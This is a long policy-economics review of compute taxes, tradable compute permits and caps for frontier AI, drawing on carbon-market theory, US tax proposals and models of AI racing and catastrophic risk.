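In a February 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a narrower cap. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on their compute and signs of what the model can do. It would then cap the total compute for those runs over a given period and require developers to hold tradable permits for their share. Christoph doesn't suggest a level for the cap. Revenue from auctioning permits could pay for audits and safety evaluations in countries that lack them.

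The permits are "risk-weighted". Independent evaluators give each developer a multiplier, and a developer with better safeguards needs fewer permits for the same compute. If the regulator issues 100 permits, developers can use 100 units of compute in total when each has a multiplier of 1, or 200 units if they all improve their safeguards and earn a multiplier of 0.5. The scheme therefore caps the evaluators' estimate of total risk, while the amount of compute can rise.

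Bornstein and Bedi's proposal, from January 2026, covers only inference, the computing that a model does when people use it. They leave out training because they fear that a blanket cap would harm research. Their goals are to save energy and to help universities and small companies compete. Large AI companies would receive free annual allowances for electricity, according to the formula

allowances = operations × benchmark × assistance factor.

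The benchmark is the electricity that an efficient company needs per operation, and the regulator can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise a company.

Suppose the benchmark gives two companies 10 allowances each for the same amount of inference. One needs only 8 and can sell 2 to the other, which needs 12. If both companies double their inference, the formula eventually gives them 40 allowances in total instead of 20, and they use twice as much electricity. Despite its name, the scheme works more like an efficiency standard with trading than like a cap.

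Bornstein and Bedi do prove that companies would use less compute, but in the proof each company has a fixed number of allowances and can trade them at a fixed price b. It then chooses

x = [k/(a + b)]^(1/(k + 1))

operations, where a is its own cost per operation and k describes how quickly extra computing improves the results. If k and a are both 1, a price of 3 halves the company's operations. The number of allowances does not appear in the formula, so a tax of b per operation would have exactly the same effect.

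### The American debate about taxes

In March 2026 Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, called on the government to stop taxing labour and tax AI instead (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*). According to PYMNTS, Yang wants the revenue to go straight to ordinary people. PYMNTS describes two forms of compute tax, one that data-centre operators would pay and another that businesses and consumers would pay on each token, the small unit of text that a language model processes.

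The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has described a compute tax as "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted in Michel, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*). The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while wages shrink as a share of income. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood argue that taxing capital directly becomes necessary only if AI systems start to absorb much of the economy's output.

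Members of Congress have made more specific proposals. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the House bill in the table below. *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* (Skye Jacobs) describes Senator Warren's plan, and *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (Mayer Brown, 2026) covers Senator Wyden's draft.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Who pays | Purpose |
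|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, May 2026 article | Energy use of data centres | Not set | AI companies with large data centres | Relief from power bills, investment in workers |
| Jacobs, Casar and Foushee, August 2026 bill | Value of tokens or AI revenue, whichever raises more | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising once unemployment passes 5% | Major AI companies | Creating jobs |
| Wyden, autumn 2026 draft | Data-centre revenue | Not set, but higher for the largest cloud companies | Data-centre operators | Help for affected communities and workers |

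Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 per cent tax on data-centre revenue. Even a much lower rate could be heavy, because companies owe a revenue tax whether or not they make a profit. If profits are 10 per cent of revenue, a 3 per cent revenue tax takes 30 per cent of those profits. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that a low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the country.

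None of these federal taxes is law, and bills that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress may find it easier to withdraw existing tax breaks than to pass the whole Wyden package. One such proposal, from Senator Mark Warner, would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

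Faivre and Cen report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

### Why the two kinds of proposal rarely meet

Dario Amodei has supported a tax as well as a slowdown. The tax, which Osmonbekov reports as 3 per cent of the revenue from using AI models, is meant to spread the gains from AI, not to buy time for safety research.

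The same division appears in the longer surveys. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms. Ramzanali wants them to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of large companies. The summary does not include preventing a catastrophe among these aims.

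Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among the harms that a tax might address. They argue that when building a model is itself dangerous and the harm is irreversible, the tax should fall close to that activity, before anyone uses the model. But they acknowledge that the right rate would be hard to find because an unlikely catastrophe is hard to quantify. The designs they work through in detail address lost payroll taxes and the burden that data centres place on water and power supplies.

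A tax that suits one goal may do little for another. Bornstein and Bedi cite a 2024 proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centres' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce pollution. The tax on a chip that draws one kilowatt all year, including its cooling, would be about 456 dollars. Since an H100 chip costs about 30,000 dollars, the tax would hardly discourage anyone from training a larger model.

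Raising revenue and slowing AI can also conflict. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

Growiec and colleagues compare permits with taxes only on how well they reduce inequality. In their model, a compute tax and compute permits have the same effect if the government shares the revenue equally. Permits may be harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything. A token tax does less in the long run because they expect income to shift from AI software to the scarce machines that run it. Their comparison assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover, so it cannot show which instrument would make one less likely.

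### What each instrument has to measure

Christoph points out that cloud companies already track compute by the chip-hour to bill for it. Records also exist for other units, but each is incomplete.

| Unit | Who can count it | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers, customs officers, inspectors | How much the owner uses them, and for what |
| Chip-hours | Cloud companies | Companies that use their own data centres, unless they must report too |
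| Electricity | Power companies | Which part is for AI, and how much computing it pays for |
| Operations in a training run | The developer, with an auditor to check | Large projects that a developer splits into smaller runs |
| Tokens sold | The company that sells them | Training, and models that a company uses only internally |

Converting between units requires more information. A chip running at half capacity performs half as many operations in an hour as it would at full capacity, so an inspector who knows only the chip-hours can't tell exactly how large a training run was. Christoph's permits also need evaluators whom both developers and the regulator trust, since a lower multiplier would be worth a lot of money to a developer.

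How accurate the count must be depends on the goal. A token tax that misses 5 per cent of sales loses the government about 5 per cent of the revenue, but a safety cap may fail completely if it misses a single very large training run.

Christoph would enforce the permits with random audits and escalating penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying. If audits catch one violation in ten, the fine must be more than ten times what the violator saves. This could deter a company that mainly wants to avoid buying permits, but it may not deter one that expects a hidden training run to give it a decisive lead.

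Plan A therefore relies on much closer inspection of data centres and factories. Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that a secret project would need 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale.

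Close inspection has its own cost. Christoph warns that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private research.

### Moving abroad

Companies could avoid a national tax or cap by computing in another country. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage" and would give out free allowances to prevent it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, instead propose collecting a token tax at the point of sale, so a provider with American customers would owe the same tax wherever its servers were.

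A point-of-sale tax protects revenue but doesn't control where companies train their models. For catastrophic risk, that control matters more than revenue, because a disaster that began abroad would spread to other countries. A safety cap therefore needs either the agreement of every country with enough chips or control over where the chips go.

In November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details. Such a tax could discourage relocation, though his stated aim is more data centres at home, not less computing.

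Plan A deals with relocation through an international agreement, but the countries would first have to divide up the cap. According to the LessWrong review, there is no obvious way to do this. Equal robot limits per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has.

### Useful applications

A general compute tax makes medical research and office software more expensive along with dangerous AI training. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes a Brookings study that compares such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Gordon and Patel similarly argue that the cost of a token tax can spread through the economy because companies use AI to produce other goods and services.

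Christoph would cap only high-stakes training and let developers trade permits, so that the permits go to the most valuable projects. Aguirre would exempt weaker systems from strict liability. Both approaches protect ordinary uses, but they give companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. Christoph accepts that developers might split their work into smaller runs to stay under it.

### Cheaper compute and better algorithms

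An unchanged tax on compute has less effect as compute gets cheaper. Suppose a unit of compute costs 10 dollars and a 2-dollar tax raises the price to 12. If the pre-tax price falls to 5 dollars, buyers pay 7 dollars with the same 2-dollar tax, or 6 dollars with a 20 per cent tax. Either way, they have a reason to use more compute. To keep the taxed price at 12 dollars, the government would have to raise the tax to 7 dollars. An electricity tax has a similar weakness, because newer chips perform more operations per kilowatt-hour.

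A law can adjust the tax rate automatically. The House bill, for example, ties the rate to unemployment. A tax meant to slow AI could instead rise when the price of compute fell or total use grew too quickly.

Better algorithms have a similar effect on a fixed cap. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, after three years the same cap allows a model that would once have needed eight times as much compute. A tight limit also encourages developers to look for more efficient algorithms. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls on chips had this effect in China, where the company DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of their computing cost.

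A regulator can respond by lowering the cap over time. The European Union tightened its carbon cap after initially issuing too many permits, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 per cent. But an AI regulator would have to predict how quickly algorithms will improve, or test what new models can do and adjust the cap afterwards.

Plan A also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which should weaken the race much as open publication does in Gan's model. The LessWrong review supports this requirement only if governments can stop covert projects, since those projects could also use the published algorithms.

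### Protection for the largest companies

Free permits based on past use give the most permits to the companies that already have the most compute. Bornstein and Bedi prefer their efficiency benchmark because a small company with efficient models could earn money by selling allowances. Large companies would still receive more allowances because they perform more operations. An auction avoids giving permits away, but the richest companies could outbid the others. Benchekroun and Long's warning about a large firm that buys up permits to drive out its rivals would also apply.

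Taxes can also favour incumbents. If the government taxes only purchases of data-centre compute, a company can avoid the tax by building its own data centre, which small companies cannot afford to do. Faivre and Cen propose taxing a company's use of its own data centres as well. Because this use has no sale price, the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of compute, which again requires a reliable meter inside the company.

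## What the results imply for compute caps and compute taxes

Nobody appears to have published a model that compares a compute tax with a compute cap when developers know more than the regulator about the value of compute. Results for carbon, oil and small permit markets partly fill that gap, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for compute. Applying them to compute is therefore mostly inference, and published models of AI directly support only a few steps in the reasoning.

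### What accumulates

Suppose the dangerous stock is the world's installed AI chips, and a fifth of them wear out each year. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, Newell and Pizer's multiplier makes the marginal damage curve about 2.6 times as steep as it would be if only the first year's harm counted. If the stock is instead cumulative training compute, nothing wears out, because trained models and the knowledge behind them remain. The multiplier is then 21 if the danger lasts indefinitely, or about 2 if it lasts only two years.

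The stock's growth rate matters more here than its decay rate. A carbon tax works well mainly because one year's emissions barely change the stock. In the first section's example, factories that emitted 10 per cent more for a year raised the stock by 0.1 per cent. If cumulative compute doubles every six months, three quarters of the total at the end of a year was added that year, so using 10 per cent more compute during the year raises the total by 7.5 per cent. The marginal damage curve for compute could still be flat, but the size of the existing stock no longer guarantees it.

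In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the stock is the distance D above the safety threshold, which shrinks during a pause by a fixed amount a year, not by a percentage. Let the hazard rate be κD, and let safety advance at speed g. A pause then takes D/g units of time to remove the danger, and the average hazard on the way is κD/2, so the cumulative hazard is

κD²/(2g).

In the example, g is 0.5 and κ is about 6.4. A pause that starts at a distance of 0.1 carries a 6 per cent chance of disaster, and one that starts at 0.2 carries a 23 per cent chance. The marginal damage curve has slope κ/g, so slow safety research makes it steeper, and a steeper curve favours a cap over a tax.

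### What a danger threshold does

A threshold favours a cap only if the regulator knows roughly where it is. Suppose a disaster costing 100 billion dollars happens once total compute passes some level. If the regulator knows that the level is 5 units, marginal damage is zero up to that point and then enormous. A cap just below 5 units avoids the disaster, but a tax set slightly too low does not.

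Suppose the level of compute that triggers the harm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 units. Each unit of compute then adds 10 billion dollars of expected damage. The marginal damage curve is flat, so the slope rule favours a tax, even though the harm is sudden. Better evidence about where the danger starts would therefore strengthen the case for a cap.

### Better algorithms as a shock

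For carbon, a cap can beat a tax even when the damage curve is flat, because a lasting change in abatement costs also changes the harm from a tonne. The link between costs and harm can be more direct for compute. A better algorithm makes each unit of compute more valuable to a developer, and if it makes the resulting system more capable, it can also make each unit more dangerous.

This example uses the same slopes as the carbon example, with f equal to 2 dollars and b to 0.4, so b/f is 0.2. If a discovery raises the value of another unit of compute by 2 dollars, developers use one more unit under a fixed tax and no more under a fixed cap. When the intercept ratio φ is zero, the cap's loss is 25 times the tax's. When φ is 0.5, the ideal increase in compute is 0.42 units, so the tax's loss is about twice the cap's.

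For frontier training, φ could be higher still. Suppose a new algorithm doubles what each unit of compute can do, and both profit and danger depend only on this effective compute. The ideal amount of effective compute hasn't changed, so developers should use half as many chips. Under a fixed cap, effective compute doubles. Under a fixed tax, its price halves, and the result depends on how much more of it developers buy:

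- If they buy less than twice as much, they use fewer chips than before, and the tax does better than the cap.
- If they buy more than twice as much, they use more chips, and the cap does better, although it is now too loose.

Developers have used more and more compute while algorithms improved, which fits the second case. But cheaper chips and a large increase in investment could also explain the growth.

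In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) link value to danger in a model of AI adoption. They assume that damage rises with productivity, because more capable systems would do more harm if people misused or lost control of them. They find that if damage is proportional to the productivity gain, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

A breakthrough in safety research could instead make a model both easier to sell and less dangerous, which would make φ negative and favour a tax. As with carbon, a discovery affects this comparison only if developers learn of it before the regulator does.

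*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates which past innovations researchers could still have developed under various fixed compute caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps that might slow it are 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

### Few developers and a powerful chip supplier

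Market structure favours a tax over a cap. In a country with three frontier developers, the market for compute permits would be very thin, and each developer would gain by understating its demand, as in Karp's model.

The chip supplier could cause a larger transfer. Suppose a government auctions permits to buy a million new chips. Buyers value the millionth chip at 50,000 dollars and the supplier charges 30,000, so a permit is worth 20,000. If the supplier raises its price to 50,000, it still sells a million chips, but the permits become worthless and the supplier gets the 20 billion dollars that the government would have raised.

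Growiec and colleagues find that compute taxes and permits are equivalent, but this equivalence fails if the supplier captures the permit revenue, because citizens then lose their dividend.

The oil parallel holds even though a chip supplier bears only a small part of the harm from an AI catastrophe. Wirl's cartel suffers no climate damage and can still take the permit revenue, because it needs only market power and a fixed number of permits. If the supplier did expect to lose something, it would sell less. With a straight-line demand curve, a supplier that expects each chip to cost it $10,000 in lost future profits raises its price by $5,000.

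The parallel is weaker in other respects. Chips last for years, and the supplier cannot raise the price of those it has already sold, so it could capture less under a cap on chip-hours than under a cap on purchases. Large AI companies that design their own chips also limit what an outside supplier can charge, as shale producers limit what an oil cartel can charge. Nvidia is also American, so if it captured the value of American permits, the money would stay in the country and the government could tax the profits. But a European government would be in much the same position as an oil importer.

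### Can a slightly wrong tax restart the race?

Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm's payoff is linear in speed, and the last unit of speed is worth as much to it as the first. This corresponds to f close to zero in Weitzman's formula, and the cap's advantage grows without limit as f approaches zero. If the value of speed were the same at all times, a tax just below that value would leave firms racing and a tax just above it would make them stop, while a cap could hold them at any speed.

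Adding a tax to Fudenberg and Koh's example gives a milder answer. Suppose a firm at full speed pays a share τ of its current profit in tax, and a firm at half speed pays half as much. Safety advances at half speed, and without a tax the firms may either race at full speed or keep pace with safety.

Consider a firm that is on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Per dollar of current profit, racing is worth (1 − τ)/2.9. If the leader slows to half speed for a moment, it keeps 1 − τ/2 of its profit but loses value at a rate of 3, from discounting and its shrinking lead, less its own progress. Slowing down pays if

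3(1 − τ)/2.9 < 1 − τ/2,

which holds once τ exceeds 6.5 per cent. Racing by both firms is then no longer an equilibrium.

A tax can also be too high. If both firms keep pace with safety, each gets 0.4(1 − τ/2). A firm that stops for good while its rival continues gets 1/3.5, or about 0.286, so firms prefer to stop once τ exceeds 57 per cent. Between 6.5 and 57 per cent, keeping pace with safety is better for a firm than racing or stopping. A government that aimed for a 20 per cent tax but set it at 10 or 40 would still get the same speed.

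The tax rate can be this imprecise because a firm below the safety threshold gains by catching up and a firm above it runs into danger. That is no longer true if the government wants a speed of 0.25 to leave a margin of safety. At a tax of 56 per cent, a firm whose rival keeps pace with the threshold also keeps pace, and at 58 per cent it stops. No tax between those rates gives the firm a reason to choose 0.25, so the government would need a cap.

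Research compute has diminishing returns in Gan's racing model, where quadrupling it only doubles a lab's speed, but labs still respond strongly to small changes in incentives. If a head start were half as decisive as Gan assumes, labs would devote 8 per cent of their compute to capability research instead of 50, and the takeoff period would last about 29 months. If it were twice as decisive, they would devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the period would last about 15 months. A regulator that set a tax without knowing how decisive a head start is could miss its target badly, whereas a limit on the research share would hold in both cases.

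### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

A tax can also fail because developers disagree with the regulator about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can release an AI system to everyone, test it on a limited number of users, or withhold it. Testing may reveal how harmful the system is before the developer decides whether to release it to everyone. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm, and the regulator cannot observe exactly how optimistic the developer is.

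Making the developer pay for the harm afterwards works only if the developer and society expect the same harm. Suppose a release would earn 50 million dollars and society expects 100 million of harm. A developer that expects only 20 million of harm will release the system even if it is liable for every dollar. Limited liability makes this worse, because a company can't pay more than it has.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance. But the right charge depends on how optimistic each developer is, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A single tax rate is right only on average, so the most optimistic developers test their systems on too many people.

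A limit on the number of users solves the problem. Every developer wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows, so each tests on exactly that many. After the test, the regulator either approves the full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy gives the best possible outcome in their model, even with limited liability.

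This result is consistent with the comparison of taxes and caps for carbon. Private optimism raises a developer's demand for compute without making the compute more useful or less harmful, so ideally the amount of compute would not respond to it. This is the case φ = 1, in which a cap is perfect. The argument assumes that society's estimate is the right one to use. If developers are optimistic because they understand their systems better, a strict cap makes no use of that knowledge.

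The paper models a limit on users, not compute, and a single developer with no rival to race. Applying the result to training compute goes beyond what the paper shows, but private optimism seems at least as likely there, since experts disagree widely about the danger of future systems.

Gans, an economist who models how regulation steers innovation, finds that in many scenarios liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions. This finding fits harms that courts can measure and companies can pay for, but it is harder to apply to a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts.

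### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

A tax and a binding cap both make compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines whether this makes AI safer. In its model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, but a disaster would hurt all of them.

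Let performance rise with the compute behind it to the power y, and safety with the compute behind it to the power x. Safety also falls with performance to the power z, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, it multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

c^(x − yz).

If x and y are both 0.5, halving all compute raises the odds of a safe outcome by about 41 per cent when z is 2, but lowers them by about 16 per cent when z is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price improves safety if and only if z is greater than x/y. They tested this numerically at many points but did not prove it.

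Without uncertainty, a cap with competitively traded permits raises the price of compute just as a tax does, so the same condition applies to both. Exempting safety research from either instrument would avoid part of the problem, though developers would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

Prices can also affect developers unequally. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals cannot compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely if it leads a rival to put less effort into safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues add that a chip supplier with market power can influence developers' safety choices through its prices, so its discounts could reinforce or undermine a government's tax.

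### If a catastrophe leaves no later period

The case for a carbon tax is stronger under feedback policies because a government that sets the tax too low sees emissions rise and can raise the rate. But nobody could correct a compute policy after a catastrophe that ended human control over AI.

The possibility of a permanent loss doesn't by itself make a cap better than a tax. If every unit of compute adds the same small probability of such a loss, expected marginal damage is high but flat, and a high tax is still better under the slope rule. Marginal damage can also fall as the danger grows. Raising the cumulative hazard from 0 to 0.1 adds 9.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, while raising it from 1.4 to 1.5 adds only 2.3 points, because a catastrophe is already likely.

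There may be little time to adjust a tax, which weakens the case for one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an 18-month full-speed takeoff in which the hazard rate rises from 0.005 to 1.2 a month. Three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A legislature that revised a tax once a year could see no sign of trouble at one revision and have no chance to make another.

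A regulator can still learn until a catastrophe happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society finds out over time whether a technology is dangerous, and some harm cannot be undone. They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up. A rule that treats every sector alike, such as a general compute tax, helps but is usually not enough.

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a firm learns about a dangerous and irreversible technology both by developing it and by waiting. Restraint preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives. An adaptive speed limit, which is a quantity rule that changes with the evidence, performs well however the firm learns, and it is the only rule with this property that the regulator would not later want to change. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly finds that quotas that vary with the regulator's beliefs give the best worst-case guarantee,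 while other rules can do far worse, in some cases arbitrarily so.

Both results depend on a worst-case standard, which tends to favour quantity regulation. An adaptive limit also gives developers a reason to hide bad news, just as a tax or cap that gets revised gives firms a reason to manipulate what the regulator sees.

### A limit on compute is not a limit on danger

Gan's paper on risk ceilings also relates AI regulation to Weitzman's choice, but with different instruments. Because it is unknown how much protection safety research provides, a ceiling on the monthly hazard fixes the danger and lets the delay vary. A rule about how labs divide their compute fixes the dates instead, so the danger varies.

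In the main scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that feared a foreign rival might abandon the ceiling long before then.

A limit on research compute would end on schedule, but it could leave people less safe. If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 per cent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the labs spend longer with dangerous models at every stage. Under the same assumption, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the labs later get through the most dangerous stages faster. That result would weaken or reverse if very fast progress were disproportionately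 dangerous.

Neither rule is a tax. Under a compute tax, developers would still choose their own speed, so the tax would fix neither the dates nor the level of danger. It is therefore poorly suited to a government that has promised its public fixed dates or a fixed level of danger.

How developers allocate their compute may matter as much as the total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers sacrifices less if they will receive more than 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period, because slowing capability research would delay the benefits they get from that compute.

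If the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would normally receive during the takeoff period, the compute used for those services can go to safety research. Moving it, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

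These results suggest that a tax on AI services could be useful even if it does not slow AI development, because it could pay for safety research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund such research. The government would have to buy compute for safety work, since in the model the gain comes from how the chips are used.

### Combining a tax and a cap

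A cap with a minimum permit price is the simplest hybrid. If demand for compute slumps, the cap stops binding, but developers still pay the minimum. The minimum also limits how much of the permit revenue a chip supplier can capture.

A maximum price is riskier for compute than for carbon. In Pizer's simulation, selling extra permits at a fixed price prevented huge losses when the economy grew unexpectedly fast. With compute, a very high permit price could mean that a developer has found a much better algorithm, and the government would then sell extra permits at the most dangerous moment.

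A tax rate that rises with total compute lies between a fixed tax and a fixed cap. Karp's smart tax assumes that each polluter suffers an equal share of the damage. If developers bear almost none of the harm, the same reasoning gives a schedule with slope

[n/(n + 1)] × (b + φf)/(1 − φ),

where n is the number of developers. The table uses three developers, with f equal to 2 and b to 0.4 as before.

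| Intercept ratio φ | Increase in the tax rate for each extra unit of total compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.30 |
| 0.4 | $1.50 |
| 0.5 | $2.10 |
| 0.8 | $7.50 |
| 1 | No finite slope: a fixed cap |

The more private discoveries raise danger along with value, the more the tax should resemble a cap. The small number of developers makes such a tax practical.

If φ is above 1, the government should reduce the number of permits when their price rises. But developers would then gain by keeping the price low, and in a small market they already have a reason to understate their demand. Testing new models directly would be a safer way to decide when to tighten the cap.

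The unit taxed also needs revision. Irwin and colleagues point out that if an algorithm halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on operations collects half as much from the same output. They therefore prefer a token tax for raising revenue. A tax meant to limit danger could use total compute adjusted for algorithmic progress, though someone would have to measure that progress.

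The terms of a compute tax or cap can also depend on a developer's conduct. In a summary of the 2023 paper *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing compute prices alone is a promising way to improve safety, and suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. Christoph's risk-weighted permits apply a similar idea to a cap. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman's work points towards both a machine-learning tax and restrictions on particular uses.

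A tax with a sudden jump can also reproduce a cap exactly. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that takes all of a developer's revenue if its choices depart from the efficient ones. A government could tax compute moderately up to a hard limit and forbid any use beyond it. In the two-firm race, a wide range of moderate tax rates removes the racing equilibrium, and the hard limit would protect against a rate set outside that range. To set the limit, the government would still need to know roughly how much compute is dangerous.
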